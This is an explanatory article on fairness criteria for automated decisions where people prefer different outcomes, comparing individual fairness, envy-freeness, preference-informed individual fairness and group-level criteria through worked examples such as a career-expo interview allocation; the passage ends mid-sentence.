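# Fair automated decisions when people want different outcomes

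## Individual fairness and envy-freeness: what each asks of a decision system

Algorithmic fairness studies when software that makes decisions about people treats them justly, and how to build or check such software. In its standard examples, a decision has two possible outcomes, such as a bank granting or refusing a loan, or a court releasing or detaining a defendant. Everyone wants the loan or the release, so a test for unfairness can count who gets it.

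Many decision systems choose among more than two outcomes. Job sites pick a few openings from thousands to show each visitor, and ad networks do the same with advertisements. Universities fill interview slots at career fairs, and matching software assigns new doctors to hospital residencies. People often disagree about which outcome is best. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of job seekers who differ in how much they care about geography, work-life balance and company culture. A posting in Denver may appeal to one engineer and be useless to another with the same résumé.

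Individual fairness and envy-freeness are the usual starting points for treating individuals fairly, but they diverge when people want different outcomes. Individual fairness, which comes from computer science, depends on people's qualifications and not their preferences, while envy-freeness, which comes from economics, depends on their preferences and not their qualifications.

### Four students and three employers

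Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. A university is organizing a career expo for software developer jobs and can give each graduating student at most one interview. It judges students by their computer science grades, which Kim and colleagues assume are an unbiased measure that suits every employer equally well. Students i, j and k have equally good grades. Student l wants exactly what i wants but has much lower grades.

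| Student | Grades | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | high | X | Y | Z |
| j | high | Y | Z | X |
| k | high | Z | X | Y |
| l | low | X | Y | Z |

Suppose a first choice is worth 3 points to a student, a second choice 2, a third choice 1, and no interview 0.

An **allocation** lists the probability that one person receives each outcome. Student i might get an interview with employer X with probability 0.5, Y with 0.3 and Z with 0.2, while student j's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A guaranteed interview with X is also an allocation, with probability 1 on X. A **policy**, written π, gives every person an allocation, so π(i) is the allocation i gets. For example, a policy could have everyone draw an employer from a hat, or it could give students with high grades their first choice and the rest nothing.

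The **total variation distance** between two allocations is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn the first into the second. To compute it, add up the differences outcome by outcome and halve the sum:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

For the two lotteries above, the differences are 0.3 for X, 0 for Y and 0.3 for Z, so the distance is 0.3. Moving a probability of 0.3 from X to Z turns i's lottery into j's. The distance is 0 between identical allocations and 1, the maximum, between X for certain and Y for certain.

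Finally, a **similarity metric** assigns every pair of people a number d(i, j) from 0 to 1 for how different they are with respect to the task, where 0 means they must count as alike. In the expo, d is 0 between any two of i, j and k. Suppose it is 1 between l and each of the others, so the university regards l as completely different from them. The distance between two people depends on the task. A man and a woman with the same finances should be at distance 0 for a credit card offer, though perhaps not for a lingerie advertisement.

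### Individual fairness

The idea of using such a metric comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). The paper starts from a newspaper story in which a tracking network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments (one was called "White Picket Fences"), and Capital One used the segment to decide which credit card to show a first-time visitor. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities toward worse credit.

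**Statistical parity**, a natural check on steering, holds when two groups receive a given decision at the same rate. If 30 of 100 women and 60 of 200 men get an interview with X, both rates are 30 percent and parity holds. With several outcomes, parity requires the two groups' average allocations to be the same, or within some small total variation distance of each other. Parity is still widely used in auditing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice as computing one such number and comparing it with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule, under which the lower rate should be at least 80 percent of the higher.

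Dwork and colleagues thought parity inadequate because a system can satisfy it and still treat particular people outrageously. A firm can meet its quota by interviewing weak minority candidates, then cite their poor performance as a reason to stop inviting minority candidates. If the ablest members of one group go into engineering and those of the other go into finance, a recruiter who selects for economics in both will hit equal rates but miss the best people in one of them. Their third example directly concerns preferences. An advertiser can show a product at equal rates to members of a group who are likely to want it and to people outside the group who almost certainly do not.

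Their alternative, **individual fairness**, is a condition on every pair of people:

D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

The allocations of any two people may differ by no more than the people themselves do, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. The allocations must be identical when d = 0, and the condition has no force when d = 1. If the university had put l at distance 0.4 from i, it could still give i the interview with X for certain, but l would then have to get X with probability at least 0.6. Such gradations require lotteries. If every decision were certain, two allocations would always be at distance 0 or 1, and a small difference in grades could never justify a small difference in treatment.

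Dwork and colleagues give the decision-maker a loss function, which measures how much it dislikes giving a particular outcome to a particular person. It may then pick the policy with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. However, they did not trust the decision-maker to choose the metric. They wanted the metric to be public and open to argument, and expected a regulator or a civil rights organization to supply it.

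Individual fairness gives strong protection to people whom the metric treats as similar, but it can fail groups that the metric places far apart. Dwork and colleagues proved that it guarantees statistical parity between two groups only when their members are distributed similarly under the metric. In one of their examples, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nine tenths of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people from the majority. A hostile lender replaces its modest loan offer to low scorers with a message designed to drive them away. The lender treats everyone with a similar score alike, yet it loses nine tenths of the minority and only one tenth of the majority.

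None of this machinery contains a place for what people want, and in the career expo that is costly. Suppose that the university gives i, j and k their first choices. Then i has X for certain and j has Y for certain, and

D(π(i), π(j)) = ½ (1 + 1 + 0) = 1, while d(i, j) = 0.

The same holds for the other two pairs, so individual fairness requires all three students to have the same allocation. It therefore forbids the policy, even though the policy gives each student their first choice. Each employer is one student's first choice, another's second and the other's third, so any common lottery over the employers is worth 6 points in total to the students. Their first choices are worth 9, and no student gains from the switch to a common lottery.

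Kim and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who has to give similar people the same outcome may well choose whatever the majority prefers. A minority with different tastes then gets the majority's favorite, under a rule meant to protect that minority from discrimination.

Setting the metric's distance between i and j to 1, because they want different things, would remove the obstacle but also the protection. The university could then send i to Z and j to X, their last choices, and still comply. Dwork and colleagues asked whether a system could apply different metrics to different users and give each user a say in what counts, but they left the question open.

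### Envy-freeness

Economists have a criterion based entirely on preferences. In 1967 Duncan Foley proposed having each person imagine trading places with every other, and "if no one is willing to change, the allocation is equitable" (quoted in Velez, 2016, *Fairness and externalities*). Jan Tinbergen had described the idea earlier (Thomson, 2007, *Fair Allocation Rules*), but Foley made it known. When people care only about what they themselves receive, the test is that no one prefers another's share to their own, a form Velez traces to Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*.

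Student l "envies" i if l would rather have i's interview, even if l wishes i all the best. The word is slightly misleading because, as Thomson points out, envy in this sense has nothing to do with resentment. The test needs only each person's own ranking of the shares, so it avoids comparisons of how much two people enjoy things, which economists are wary of making.

Balcan and Noothigattu (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, a paper with Travis Dick and Ariel Procaccia, brought the test to automated decisions about individuals. Write u_i(p) for the average number of points that i can expect from allocation p. A policy is **envy-free** if, for every pair,

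u_i(π(i)) ≥ u_i(π(j))

In the earlier example, student i expects 2.3 points from their own lottery, which has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and would expect 1.7 from student j's. Student j expects 2.1 points from their own lottery and would expect 1.8 from i's. Each prefers their own lottery, so neither envies the other. Individual fairness rules out this pair of lotteries, because they are 0.3 apart while the distance between the students is zero.

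Balcan and Noothigattu switched from similarity metrics to preferences because they doubted that anyone could produce even a credible approximation of a similarity metric for each new task. They also could not see what examples one would collect to learn it from. Preferences seemed much easier to learn because researchers already had methods for it, and an advertiser could use click rates as a stand-in. Clicks are a weak proxy for what is good for someone, but a website has many of them and no comparable record of which people are similar.

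In the paper's example, Bob is offered a credit card with a higher annual fee than Alice's. This isn't unjust if he still prefers his card, either because its rewards suit him better or because he wouldn't qualify for hers.

Unlike cakes and interview slots, advertisements and card offers are not used up when one person receives them. A company could therefore make everyone content by giving each person their favorite, so envy-freeness constrains it only when it would rather do something else. Lotteries also help here. Suppose that a site wants to show a visitor an advertisement worth nothing to them, while another visitor sees one that the first would value at 0.1. The site could show the first visitor an advertisement they value at 1, but it would lose 1 by doing so. Without randomizing, it cannot avoid envy at a smaller loss. If it can randomize, it can show that advertisement one time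 in ten. The first visitor then expects a value of 0.1 and has no reason to swap, and the site loses only 0.1 on average.

Most of the paper concerns a different difficulty. A designer can check for envy only among people whose preferences are on record, but the policy will apply to everybody else too. If the policy is unrestricted, preventing envy among everybody else is close to hopeless. Balcan and Noothigattu constructed a population with q features and 4^q types of people in which a sample of half the types is still too small. However the designer extends an envy-free policy from that sample to the rest, some preferences will almost certainly produce substantial envy in at least 4% of random pairs. With ten features, half the types is already more than 500,000 people. If the policy is instead a mixture of a few simple decision rules, the necessary sample grows only slightly faster than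 the complexity of the rules, and a policy with no envy in the sample will have little in the population.

So envy-freeness permits what individual fairness forbade. Students i, j and k can all have their first choices, since nobody wants to trade a first choice for anything. The trouble comes with l. Suppose that i has the interview with X and l has none:

u_l(π(l)) = 0, while u_l(π(i)) = 3.

So l envies i, and the policy is not envy-free. It doesn't matter that i has much better grades, because the condition doesn't consider grades. The only allocation worth 3 points to l is a guaranteed place in X. An envy-free policy that guarantees X to i must therefore guarantee it to l too, which is impossible if X has only one slot.

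Balcan and Noothigattu recognized this limit. When there are only two outcomes and everyone wants the same one, as with a loan, envy-freeness requires giving every applicant the same chance of approval, however likely they are to repay. They called these cases degenerate and confined their proposal to settings where people have richer preferences. The expo shows that the problem also arises with more than two outcomes. Preferences there are as varied as three employers allow, but two students of unequal merit with the same favorite are enough to cause it.

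Researchers still use envy-freeness. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) lists versions for groups and for rankings. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) applies it to services that recommend people to each other, requiring that nobody envy the exposure of anyone on their own side of the market. A policy that meets this requirement always exists, though it may produce fewer matches than the service could achieve without it.

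*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a formal framework for comparing fairness measures, proves that individual fairness rules out envy among people who fall in the same category on the relevant attribute. In the expo, i, j and k must then have identical allocations, so none of them can envy another. This does not extend to i and l, because individual fairness requires nothing at distance 1, while envy-freeness still rules out envy between them.

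In a year when interview slots are short, a sensible careers office might first choose to give i, j and k interviews with the employers they want and give l none. This policy violates individual fairness because the three strong students get different outcomes despite being similar, and it violates envy-freeness because l, the weak student, would prefer an outcome another student received. Kim and colleagues consider the policy reasonable and devised preference-informed individual fairness, a criterion that permits it.

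## Choosing a criterion for individuals

Individual fairness costs people most when many of them count as similar but want different things. Kim and colleagues measured the cost in **social welfare**, the sum of all people's utilities under a policy:

W(π) = Σ u_i(π(i))

The career expo's points are utilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, a student's first choice is worth 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0. Individual fairness requires students i, j and k to share the same lottery, and any such lottery has a welfare of 1.5. If they all get their first choices instead, welfare is 3.

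Individual fairness halves welfare here, but that fraction depends on the scale. On the earlier scale, even a third choice was worth one point, and the same two policies scored 6 and 9, so the loss was one third. Percentage losses in welfare mean little until someone has decided which outcomes are worth zero.

### How much welfare individual fairness can cost

The loss can be far greater than half. Suppose there are n people and m outcomes, and each person values a lottery at the average of what its outcomes are worth to them, which economists call **expected utility**. Kim and colleagues proved that the best policy overall can then have m times the welfare of the best individually fair one. If people can value lotteries in any way, it can have n times the welfare.

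Both proofs use a population in which every pair is at distance 0, so individual fairness requires a single lottery for everyone. For the first result, divide the people into m equal camps. Each camp wants one outcome, which is worth 1 to its members, and has no use for the others. When everyone gets their favorite, welfare is n. A common lottery that picks outcome c with probability p_c is worth p_c to each of the n/m people who want c. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

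W = Σ (n/m) · p_c = n/m

With 1,000 people and 10 outcomes, that is 100 instead of 1,000. Choosing a different lottery does not help, because raising one camp's probability lowers another's.

The second result requires more unusual preferences. Each person values a different favorite lottery at 1 and every other lottery at 0, so a common lottery can please at most one of the n people. Such a person might prize a 50–50 gamble and find a 51–49 gamble worthless, so m is the more realistic bound.

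These are the largest possible losses when no utility is negative. With expected utilities, the decision-maker can always give everyone the outcome with the highest total utility, which achieves at least 1/m of the best possible welfare. With arbitrary utilities, the decision-maker can find the person who values their favorite lottery most and give everyone that lottery, which achieves at least 1/n.

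Kim and colleagues found these examples unsatisfying because they treat the whole population as alike, and a rule about similar people is bound to be strict when everyone counts as similar. They proved a comparable gap for advertising with metrics that distinguish between people. The comparison also assumes that everyone can get the outcome they prefer at once, which is reasonable for advertisements but seldom for interviews.

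### Preference-informed individual fairness

**Preference-informed individual fairness** (PIIF) keeps the similarity metric but lets a person's own preferences excuse a departure from it. A policy π satisfies PIIF if, for every person i and every other person j, there is some alternative allocation p such that

D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as well as p.

The alternative p is an allocation that individual fairness would have let i have, given what j got. Nobody actually receives p. It is only a benchmark, and i must like their real allocation at least as much.

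Karni, Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings*, describe the same condition in terms of envy. Person i may envy j, provided that one could turn j's allocation into one that i doesn't envy by changing it no more than the distance between them. (Rothblum and Yona are also two of the four people who devised PIIF.)

Suppose a policy gives i, j and k their first choices and gives l, the weak student, no interview. The distance between i and j is 0, so the only possible alternative for i is exactly what j has, an interview with Y. Student i prefers X, and so passes. The other comparisons among the three strong students have the same result. Student l is at distance 1 from everyone, so any allocation can serve as the alternative, including the one l already has. Student l therefore passes too, and the careers office may adopt this policy even though it fails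 both individual fairness and envy-freeness.

PIIF still protects each strong student from getting an outcome they like less than another strong student's. Suppose that the office sends i to Z and j to X, each student's last choice. PIIF rejects this policy because i prefers X to Z. Individual fairness would accept it if the office set the distances among all three strong students to 1 to accommodate their tastes. Under PIIF, the office has no reason to adjust the metric this way, because the criterion accounts for tastes separately from the metric.

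It takes two lines to prove that PIIF relaxes both older criteria.

- If a policy is individually fair, take i's own allocation as the alternative. It is within d(i, j) of j's allocation, and i likes it as well as itself.
- If a policy is envy-free, take j's allocation as the alternative. It is at distance 0 from itself, and i, who envies nobody, likes π(i) at least as well.

Giving everyone the same lottery is individually fair and therefore satisfies PIIF, so a policy that satisfies PIIF always exists. A policy can also satisfy PIIF without being individually fair, as the expo policy does.

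PIIF also reduces to each older criterion when some information is discarded. If the metric puts everyone at distance 0, the alternative must be j's own allocation, and PIIF becomes envy-freeness. If a designer doesn't know what people want, the only allocation the designer can be sure i doesn't prefer to π(i) is π(i) itself, and PIIF becomes individual fairness. Between these extremes, PIIF gives a designer more freedom than individual fairness when tastes are more diverse, and more freedom than envy-freeness when the metric places people further apart.

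### Why adjusting the metric is not enough

Kim and colleagues proved that neither of two simpler approaches works in general. One keeps individual fairness and builds people's preferences into the metric. The other keeps envy-freeness and builds people's qualifications into the preferences.

Suppose that person i prefers allocation p to q, while person j prefers q to p. Envy-freeness allows the policy that gives each person their preferred allocation and forbids the policy that swaps them. Individual fairness cannot distinguish the two policies, because the distance between p and q is the same whoever receives which. Whatever distance the metric assigns between i and j, it either allows both policies or forbids both.

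In the other direction, suppose there are two groups, and the metric puts members of the same group at distance 0 and members of different groups at distance 1. Individual fairness then lets the first group have p and the second q, or the reverse. For envy-freeness to allow both policies, everybody must be indifferent between p and q. But then envy-freeness would also allow one member of a group to get p and another q, which individual fairness forbids, so no set of preferences makes the two criteria agree.

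A metric is limited because it gives only one distance for each pair of people. Two equally good students may both want X most, while one has Y as second choice and the other has Z. It is hard to say whether their preferences are similar. A sensible office would give them similar chances at X and different chances at Y and Z, which a single distance can't express.

PIIF allows two students at distance 0 to receive different lotteries as long as neither prefers the other's. Suppose the first student values X, Y and Z at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second values them at 1, 0 and 0.5. If the first gets X or Y with even odds and the second gets X or Z with even odds, each expects 0.75 from their own lottery and would expect only 0.5 from the other's, so the policy passes. If the first student's chance of X rises to 0.8 and their chance of Y falls to 0.2, the second student would expect 0.8 from that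 lottery, which is more than 0.75, so the policy fails.

### A test for one pair

Someone checking a policy has to decide whether a suitable alternative exists, and there are infinitely many candidates. If i has an expected utility, only the worst of them matters. Some permitted alternative is no better for i than π(i) exactly when the worst permitted alternative is no better. So i passes against j if and only if

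u_i(π(i)) ≥ the lowest u_i(p) among all p with D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

Call the right-hand side the threshold. Under total variation distance, one can find it by hand:

1. Start with j's allocation.
2. Remove probability d(i, j) from it, beginning with the outcome that i likes best and working down.
3. Put that probability on the outcome that i likes least.

No other way of moving the same amount of probability hurts i more. As a formula,

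threshold = d · w + (1 − d) · a

where w is the utility of i's least-liked outcome and a is i's average utility over the part of j's allocation that remains after step 2. Statisticians and engineers solve problems of this type when they plan for the worst probability distribution within some distance of their best estimate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) surveys the methods, which extend to other ways of measuring distance.

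For example, suppose that X, Y and Z are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to i. Person j gets X for certain, i gets Y for certain, and d(i, j) = 0.2. The worst alternative within reach moves 0.2 of the probability from X to Z:

threshold = 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · 1 = 0.8

Since Y is worth 0.9, i passes. The policy violates individual fairness for this pair because the two allocations are at distance 1, above 0.2. It also violates envy-freeness because i would rather have X. It satisfies PIIF because an individually fair decision-maker could have given i an 80% chance of X and a 20% chance of Z, and i prefers a guaranteed Y to that gamble.

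Each pair of people needs two tests, one in each direction, because whether j passes against i depends on j's utilities. A population of 1,000 people therefore needs 999,000 tests.

At intermediate distances, PIIF lets a decision-maker compensate a person with a different outcome. If the weak student l is at distance 0.4 from i, who is certain to get X, individual fairness requires that l get X with probability at least 0.6, which is impossible if X has a single slot. PIIF requires only that l's outcome be worth at least 0.6 · 3 = 1.8 points, on the earlier scale where l's choices X, Y and Z are worth 3, 2 and 1 points and no interview is worth 0. A guaranteed interview with Y is therefore enough for l, but one with Z is not.

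#### What can change the verdict

In the case with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0, individual i passes if the distance is at least 0.1. At a distance of 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 and i fails. The result also depends on three other choices, which a designer should make openly.

The pass depends on Y being worth 0.9, and a ranking doesn't include such values. When people have submitted only rankings, Karni and colleagues compare allocations by **stochastic domination**. One allocation dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of a first choice, at least as high a chance of a first or second choice, and so on down the list. Here i has no chance of X, while every alternative within 0.2 of j's allocation has at least an 80% chance of it. Person i therefore fails, because rankings alone can't establish that a guaranteed second choice makes up for missing a likely first choice.

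The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list, including those nobody receives. Here neither person gets Z, but Z makes the worst alternative much worse. If the decision-maker had only X and Y to give, the worst alternative would be an 80% chance of X and a 20% chance of Y. That is worth 0.98 to i, who would then fail the test. A company could lower everyone's threshold by adding a dreadful outcome to the list and never using it, so someone else should set the list before testing begins. Kim and colleagues take the list as given. They acknowledge that a list tailored to the majority would be a problem under all three criteria, although PIIF at least lets minorities have whichever outcomes on it they prefer.

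Finally, the definition works with any measure of distance between allocations. Dwork and colleagues also considered the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that two allocations give to the same outcome. A 1% chance of an interview and no chance at all are only 0.01 apart in total variation, but infinitely far apart under this measure. Using it would also reverse the conclusion about i. If j gets X for certain, any allocation with even a small chance of Z is infinitely far away, so the only possible alternative is X itself.

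#### Tolerances and all-or-nothing metrics

Estimates of utilities and distances contain errors, so an exact test will flag some pairs for trivial reasons. Karni and colleagues define a looser version that adds a small constant τ to every distance, capping the result at 1. With τ = 0.05, the threshold for i falls from 0.8 to 0.75. Balcan and colleagues relax envy-freeness differently, by ignoring envy below some amount β and letting up to a share α of all pairs exceed it. Their version suits an audit based on a random sample of pairs, but a policy could pass even if a few people envy others intensely.

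Karni and colleagues mostly work with metrics in which every distance is either zero or one. Such a metric sorts people into clusters, and PIIF then requires envy-freeness within each cluster and nothing between clusters. They suggest such metrics for cases like hospitals that may distinguish among medical students only by specialization. The career expo is another example, with i, j and k in one cluster and l alone in another.

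This makes PIIF much easier to apply, since nobody has to defend the difference between a distance of 0.3 and one of 0.4. But people just on either side of a cluster's edge can be treated very differently. If the university draws its line at a grade average of 3.5, a student with 3.49 has no claim to be treated similarly to a student with 3.5, however much the first envies the second.

### Metric envy-freeness

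PIIF starts from individual fairness and makes room for preferences. Kim and colleagues also tried starting from envy-freeness and making room for qualifications. The result, **metric envy-freeness** (MEF), allows i to envy j by no more than the distance between them:

u_i(π(i)) ≥ u_i(π(j)) − d(i, j)

The subtraction makes sense only if utilities and distances are on the same scale, so both run from 0 to 1. The criterion allows i no envy of j at distance 0 and any amount at distance 1. In the worked case, i values Y at 0.9 and X at 1, so i's envy is 0.1, which is within the permitted 0.2.

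How MEF relates to PIIF depends on how utilities respond to changes in an allocation. Suppose first that a small change can make only a small difference to anyone. Formally, everyone's utility function satisfies a Lipschitz condition with some constant ℓ of at least 1:

|u(p) − u(q)| ≤ ℓ · D(p, q)

Then any policy that satisfies PIIF with metric d satisfies MEF with metric ℓ · d. For any two people i and j, PIIF guarantees an alternative p that is within d(i, j) of j's allocation and that i likes no more than π(i). Since p is worth at most ℓ · d(i, j) less to i than j's allocation, the same is true of π(i). Expected utilities between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition with ℓ = 1 under total variation distance, so for them PIIF implies MEF with the same metric.

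The converse needs a reverse-Lipschitz condition, under which allocations that are far apart must also differ in utility:

D(p, q) ≤ ℓ · |u(p) − u(q)|

If everyone's utility function satisfies this condition, MEF with metric d implies PIIF with metric ℓ · d. When i does not envy j, j's allocation can serve as the alternative that PIIF requires. Otherwise i's own allocation can, because i's envy is at most d(i, j) and the two allocations are therefore at most ℓ · d(i, j) apart.

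Kim and colleagues consider the reverse condition less natural. With expected utilities and three or more outcomes, it never holds. For example, a guaranteed second choice and a coin flip between a first and a third choice are both worth 0.5 to student i, but they are at distance 1. Their utility difference is zero, so no constant multiple of it can reach that distance. With two outcomes, the condition holds for anyone who is not indifferent between them.

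Even then MEF can accept policies that it shouldn't. Kim and colleagues give an example with two people at distance 0.5 and two outcomes:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to i | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worth to j | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the policy gives B to i and A to j, so that each has the outcome they like less. Each envies the other by 0.5, exactly the distance between them, so the policy satisfies MEF. But a swap would benefit both and double welfare from 1 to 2. The policy violates PIIF because i's outcome is worth only 0.5 to i, while the worst alternative for i, an even chance of A and B, is worth 0.75. The policy also violates individual fairness and envy-freeness.

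MEF goes wrong because it deducts the full distance, as if moving half of the probability could always lower a person's expected utility by half of the scale. In this example, the worse outcome, B, is still worth 0.5 to i, so moving half of the probability from A to B lowers i's expected utility by only 0.25.

Rescaling everyone's utilities so that their worst outcome is worth 0 would fix this example but not the general problem. Suppose that X, Y and Z are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to i, and that i gets Z while j gets Y. The distance between i and j is again 0.5. MEF allows this because i's envy is no greater than that distance. PIIF does not, because it requires i's utility to be at least 0.25 and it is 0.

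That repair also shows that MEF depends on how one scales each person's utilities. PIIF does not, because each test compares two allocations using the same person's utilities, and doubling all of those utilities doesn't change how the two allocations rank. An auditor who uses PIIF therefore doesn't have to decide whether a utility of 0.6 means the same for one person as for another.

MEF is still useful as a quick check because it takes one subtraction per pair and requires no search for the worst alternative. When expected utilities are between 0 and 1, any policy that fails MEF also fails PIIF, so an auditor needs to test for PIIF only if the policy passes MEF.

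### When nobody gets anything they want

PIIF allows the policy with the highest possible welfare whenever everyone can have their favorite outcome. But it doesn't require a decision-maker to choose that policy, and Kim and colleagues constructed a case in which another policy that satisfies PIIF produces very low welfare.

For example, suppose all visitors to a website count as similar. The site can show each visitor a job advertisement, which everyone wants, or one of two game advertisements, which nobody wants. The job advertisement earns slightly more than half a cent per visitor. The first game advertisement earns one cent from each visitor in one half of the population and nothing from the other half, and the second earns one cent from each visitor in the other half and nothing from the first.

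Under individual fairness, the site must treat everyone identically. Either game advertisement would earn half a cent on average, so the site shows everyone the job advertisement, and all the visitors are happy. Under PIIF, the site can show each half of the population the game advertisement that earns money from them. Its income nearly doubles, and the visitors' welfare falls to zero. No visitor envies another, because they all find both game advertisements worthless.

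The same policy satisfies envy-freeness and every relaxation of it, including MEF. Individual fairness does better here only because people happen to like the site's most profitable uniform policy. If a single game advertisement earned the most from every person, the site could show it to everyone and still be individually fair. All four criteria compare people with each other, and a policy that neglects everyone equally satisfies any criterion of that kind.

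Kim and colleagues reply that they meant to separate preventing discrimination from pursuing good outcomes overall. A decision-maker who wants both can add a welfare floor by requiring its PIIF policy to produce at least as much welfare as a suitable individually fair policy, the benchmark. The benchmark satisfies PIIF, so at least one PIIF policy always meets the floor. In the website example, if the benchmark is to show everyone the job advertisement, no other policy meets the floor.

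How much the floor protects people depends on the benchmark policy. If the company may choose as its benchmark whichever individually fair policy earns it the most, and that policy shows everyone a useless advertisement, the floor is zero. A floor on total welfare also lets one person's gain offset another's loss. Kim and colleagues mention a stronger version that requires each person to be at least as well off as under the benchmark.

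One might expect PIIF to guarantee this already, since everyone likes what they have at least as well as an alternative that individual fairness permits. But the alternative can change from one comparison to the next, and the alternatives need not fit together into a single policy. Consider four people and four outcomes:

| Person | Dislikes | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A or B, even odds |
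| 2 | B | A or B, even odds |
| 3 | C | C or D, even odds |
| 4 | D | C or D, even odds |

Each person values the outcome they dislike at 0 and the other three at 1, so everyone's expected value is 0.5. Persons 1 and 2 count as alike, as do persons 3 and 4, and the distance between the pairs is 0.5. The policy satisfies PIIF. In the comparison of person 1 with person 3, for example, the worst alternative for person 1 moves half of the probability to A, which gives them an expected value of exactly 0.5.

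An individually fair policy must give persons 1 and 2 the same lottery, and the only shared lottery that leaves neither above 0.5 is the one they have now. The same is true of persons 3 and 4. But the two pairs' current lotteries are a distance of 1 apart, twice what individual fairness allows, so every individually fair policy would make at least one of the four better off than they are now. PIIF still accepts the current policy, while an individual floor would reject it whatever the benchmark.

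### Matching the criterion to the decision

When every applicant wants the loan, individual fairness is the simplest choice, because it needs only the metric and both PIIF and MEF are equivalent to it. Each applicant's utility is their chance of approval (counting the loan as 1 and a refusal as 0). PIIF therefore requires that no applicant's chance fall below another's by more than the distance between them, and applying this to both members of every pair gives individual fairness.

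Dwork and colleagues point out that individual fairness also has the advantage of still holding when someone else uses the results to make the final decision. If an ad network assigns two people to market segments with the same probabilities, and a bank then chooses a credit card for each segment, they will also have the same chances of getting each card. Satisfying people's preferences over segments doesn't provide this assurance, because two people may be content with their different segments until the bank attaches a poor card to one of them.

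Envy-freeness suits settings where outcomes do not run out and either people have equal claims or nobody can defend a metric. Balcan and colleagues also proved that, for simple policies, envy-freeness on a sample extends to the population. Kim and colleagues left open whether the same holds for PIIF.

Preference-informed individual fairness (PIIF) is the natural choice when people differ in both tastes and qualifications and the designer has credible information about each. Kim and colleagues showed that a linear program can find the best policy that satisfies it. PIIF assumes that a difference in treatment is fair if the people concerned prefer it, which conflicts with some anti-discrimination principles.

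| Criterion | What the designer needs | When to choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness (IF) | A similarity metric | Everyone wants the same outcome, preferences are unknown, or another party will process the results | Similar people with different tastes all get the same thing |
| Envy-freeness (EF) | Each person's preferences | Outcomes do not run out, and people have equal claims or no metric is defensible | A person with a weak claim can block an outcome for someone with a strong one |
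| Preference-informed individual fairness (PIIF) | A metric, preferences and a fixed list of outcomes | People differ in both tastes and qualifications | Everyone may get something worthless unless there is a welfare floor |
| Metric envy-freeness (MEF) | A metric, and utilities on the same 0-to-1 scale | An auditor wants a quick check before the full PIIF test | It can accept a policy under which two people would both gain by swapping |

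## Choosing a criterion for groups

Comparing two groups takes only one or two tests and no similarity metric, so auditors mostly compare groups instead of pairs of individuals. Their usual test, statistical parity, ignores what the members of a group want. Researchers have proposed several criteria that account for a group's preferences. Some assume that a group prefers whatever gives it more approvals or fewer errors, while others use what its members actually want.

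### Preferred treatment and preferred impact

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) proposed the first two criteria in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*. They consider a **classifier**, a rule that sorts people into two classes, such as applicants who get a loan and applicants who don't. They assume that everyone prefers the same class. The group benefit B_z(θ) is the share of group z that classifier θ puts in that class.

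A bank might use one classifier for women and another for men. **Preferred treatment** then requires, for every pair of groups z and z′,

B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′)

Women must get at least as many loans from the women's classifier as they would if they all applied as men, and likewise for men. **Preferred impact** compares the bank's classifier θ with a classifier θ′ that satisfies statistical parity:

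B_z(θ) ≥ B_z(θ′) for every group z

If the parity classifier would approve 40% of each group, the bank may approve 45% of one and 60% of the other. The idea comes from bargaining theory, with parity as the fixed division that two parties fall back on if they can't agree how to divide a surplus.

A bank that uses a single classifier for everyone satisfies preferred treatment, because applying as a member of another group wouldn't change an applicant's decision. A parity classifier satisfies preferred impact when compared with itself. In theory, then, neither criterion has to reduce accuracy more than the parity rule it relaxes.

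Each classifier gives an applicant a score, a weighted sum of their features, and approves everyone who scores above zero. Ideally, training would find the weights that classify the most past cases correctly while meeting the constraint on approvals. But a tiny change in the weights can flip an applicant from refusal to approval, which makes the number of approvals hard to optimize. Zafar and colleagues replaced that number with the sum of the positive scores. In this sum, one applicant with a score of 5 counts as much as five with scores of 1, so a classifier can meet the new constraint with fewer approvals.

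The first test of the method used 20,000 artificial people, about half in each class. Separate classifiers with no fairness constraint classified about 87% of them correctly. A single classifier with statistical parity classified about 57% correctly, little better than chance. Accuracy was 87% with preferred treatment and 76% with preferred impact.

Preferred treatment reduced accuracy only slightly because it required so little. The resulting classifiers approved 20% of one group and 84% of the other. They met the criterion because the second group's classifier would have approved only 17% of the first group. The criterion does not help a regulator who is worried about the 64-point gap. The classifiers trained for preferred impact had a different flaw. They approved 86% of one group, but the other group's classifier would have approved 96% of that same group.

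Zafar and colleagues repeated the comparison on three real datasets: 5,278 criminal defendants, 45,222 people from census data, and 5,832 police stops in New York. In all three, preferred treatment was about as accurate as using no constraint and much more accurate than parity. Preferred impact was also more accurate than parity, with the largest gain on the police data. Imposing both criteria at once did slightly worse than parity on the census data, perhaps because each classifier could learn only from its own group's records.

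None of this involves differences in taste. The groups differ in which features predict their behavior, while everyone in them wants the same decision.

### Separate classifiers that do no harm

A patient has no general wish for positive diagnoses, only for correct ones. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, therefore measured a group's preference by accuracy. Let R_z(h) be the share of group z that classifier h gets wrong, and let h₀ be a pooled classifier, trained on everyone without information about groups. Each group's own classifier must satisfy two conditions:

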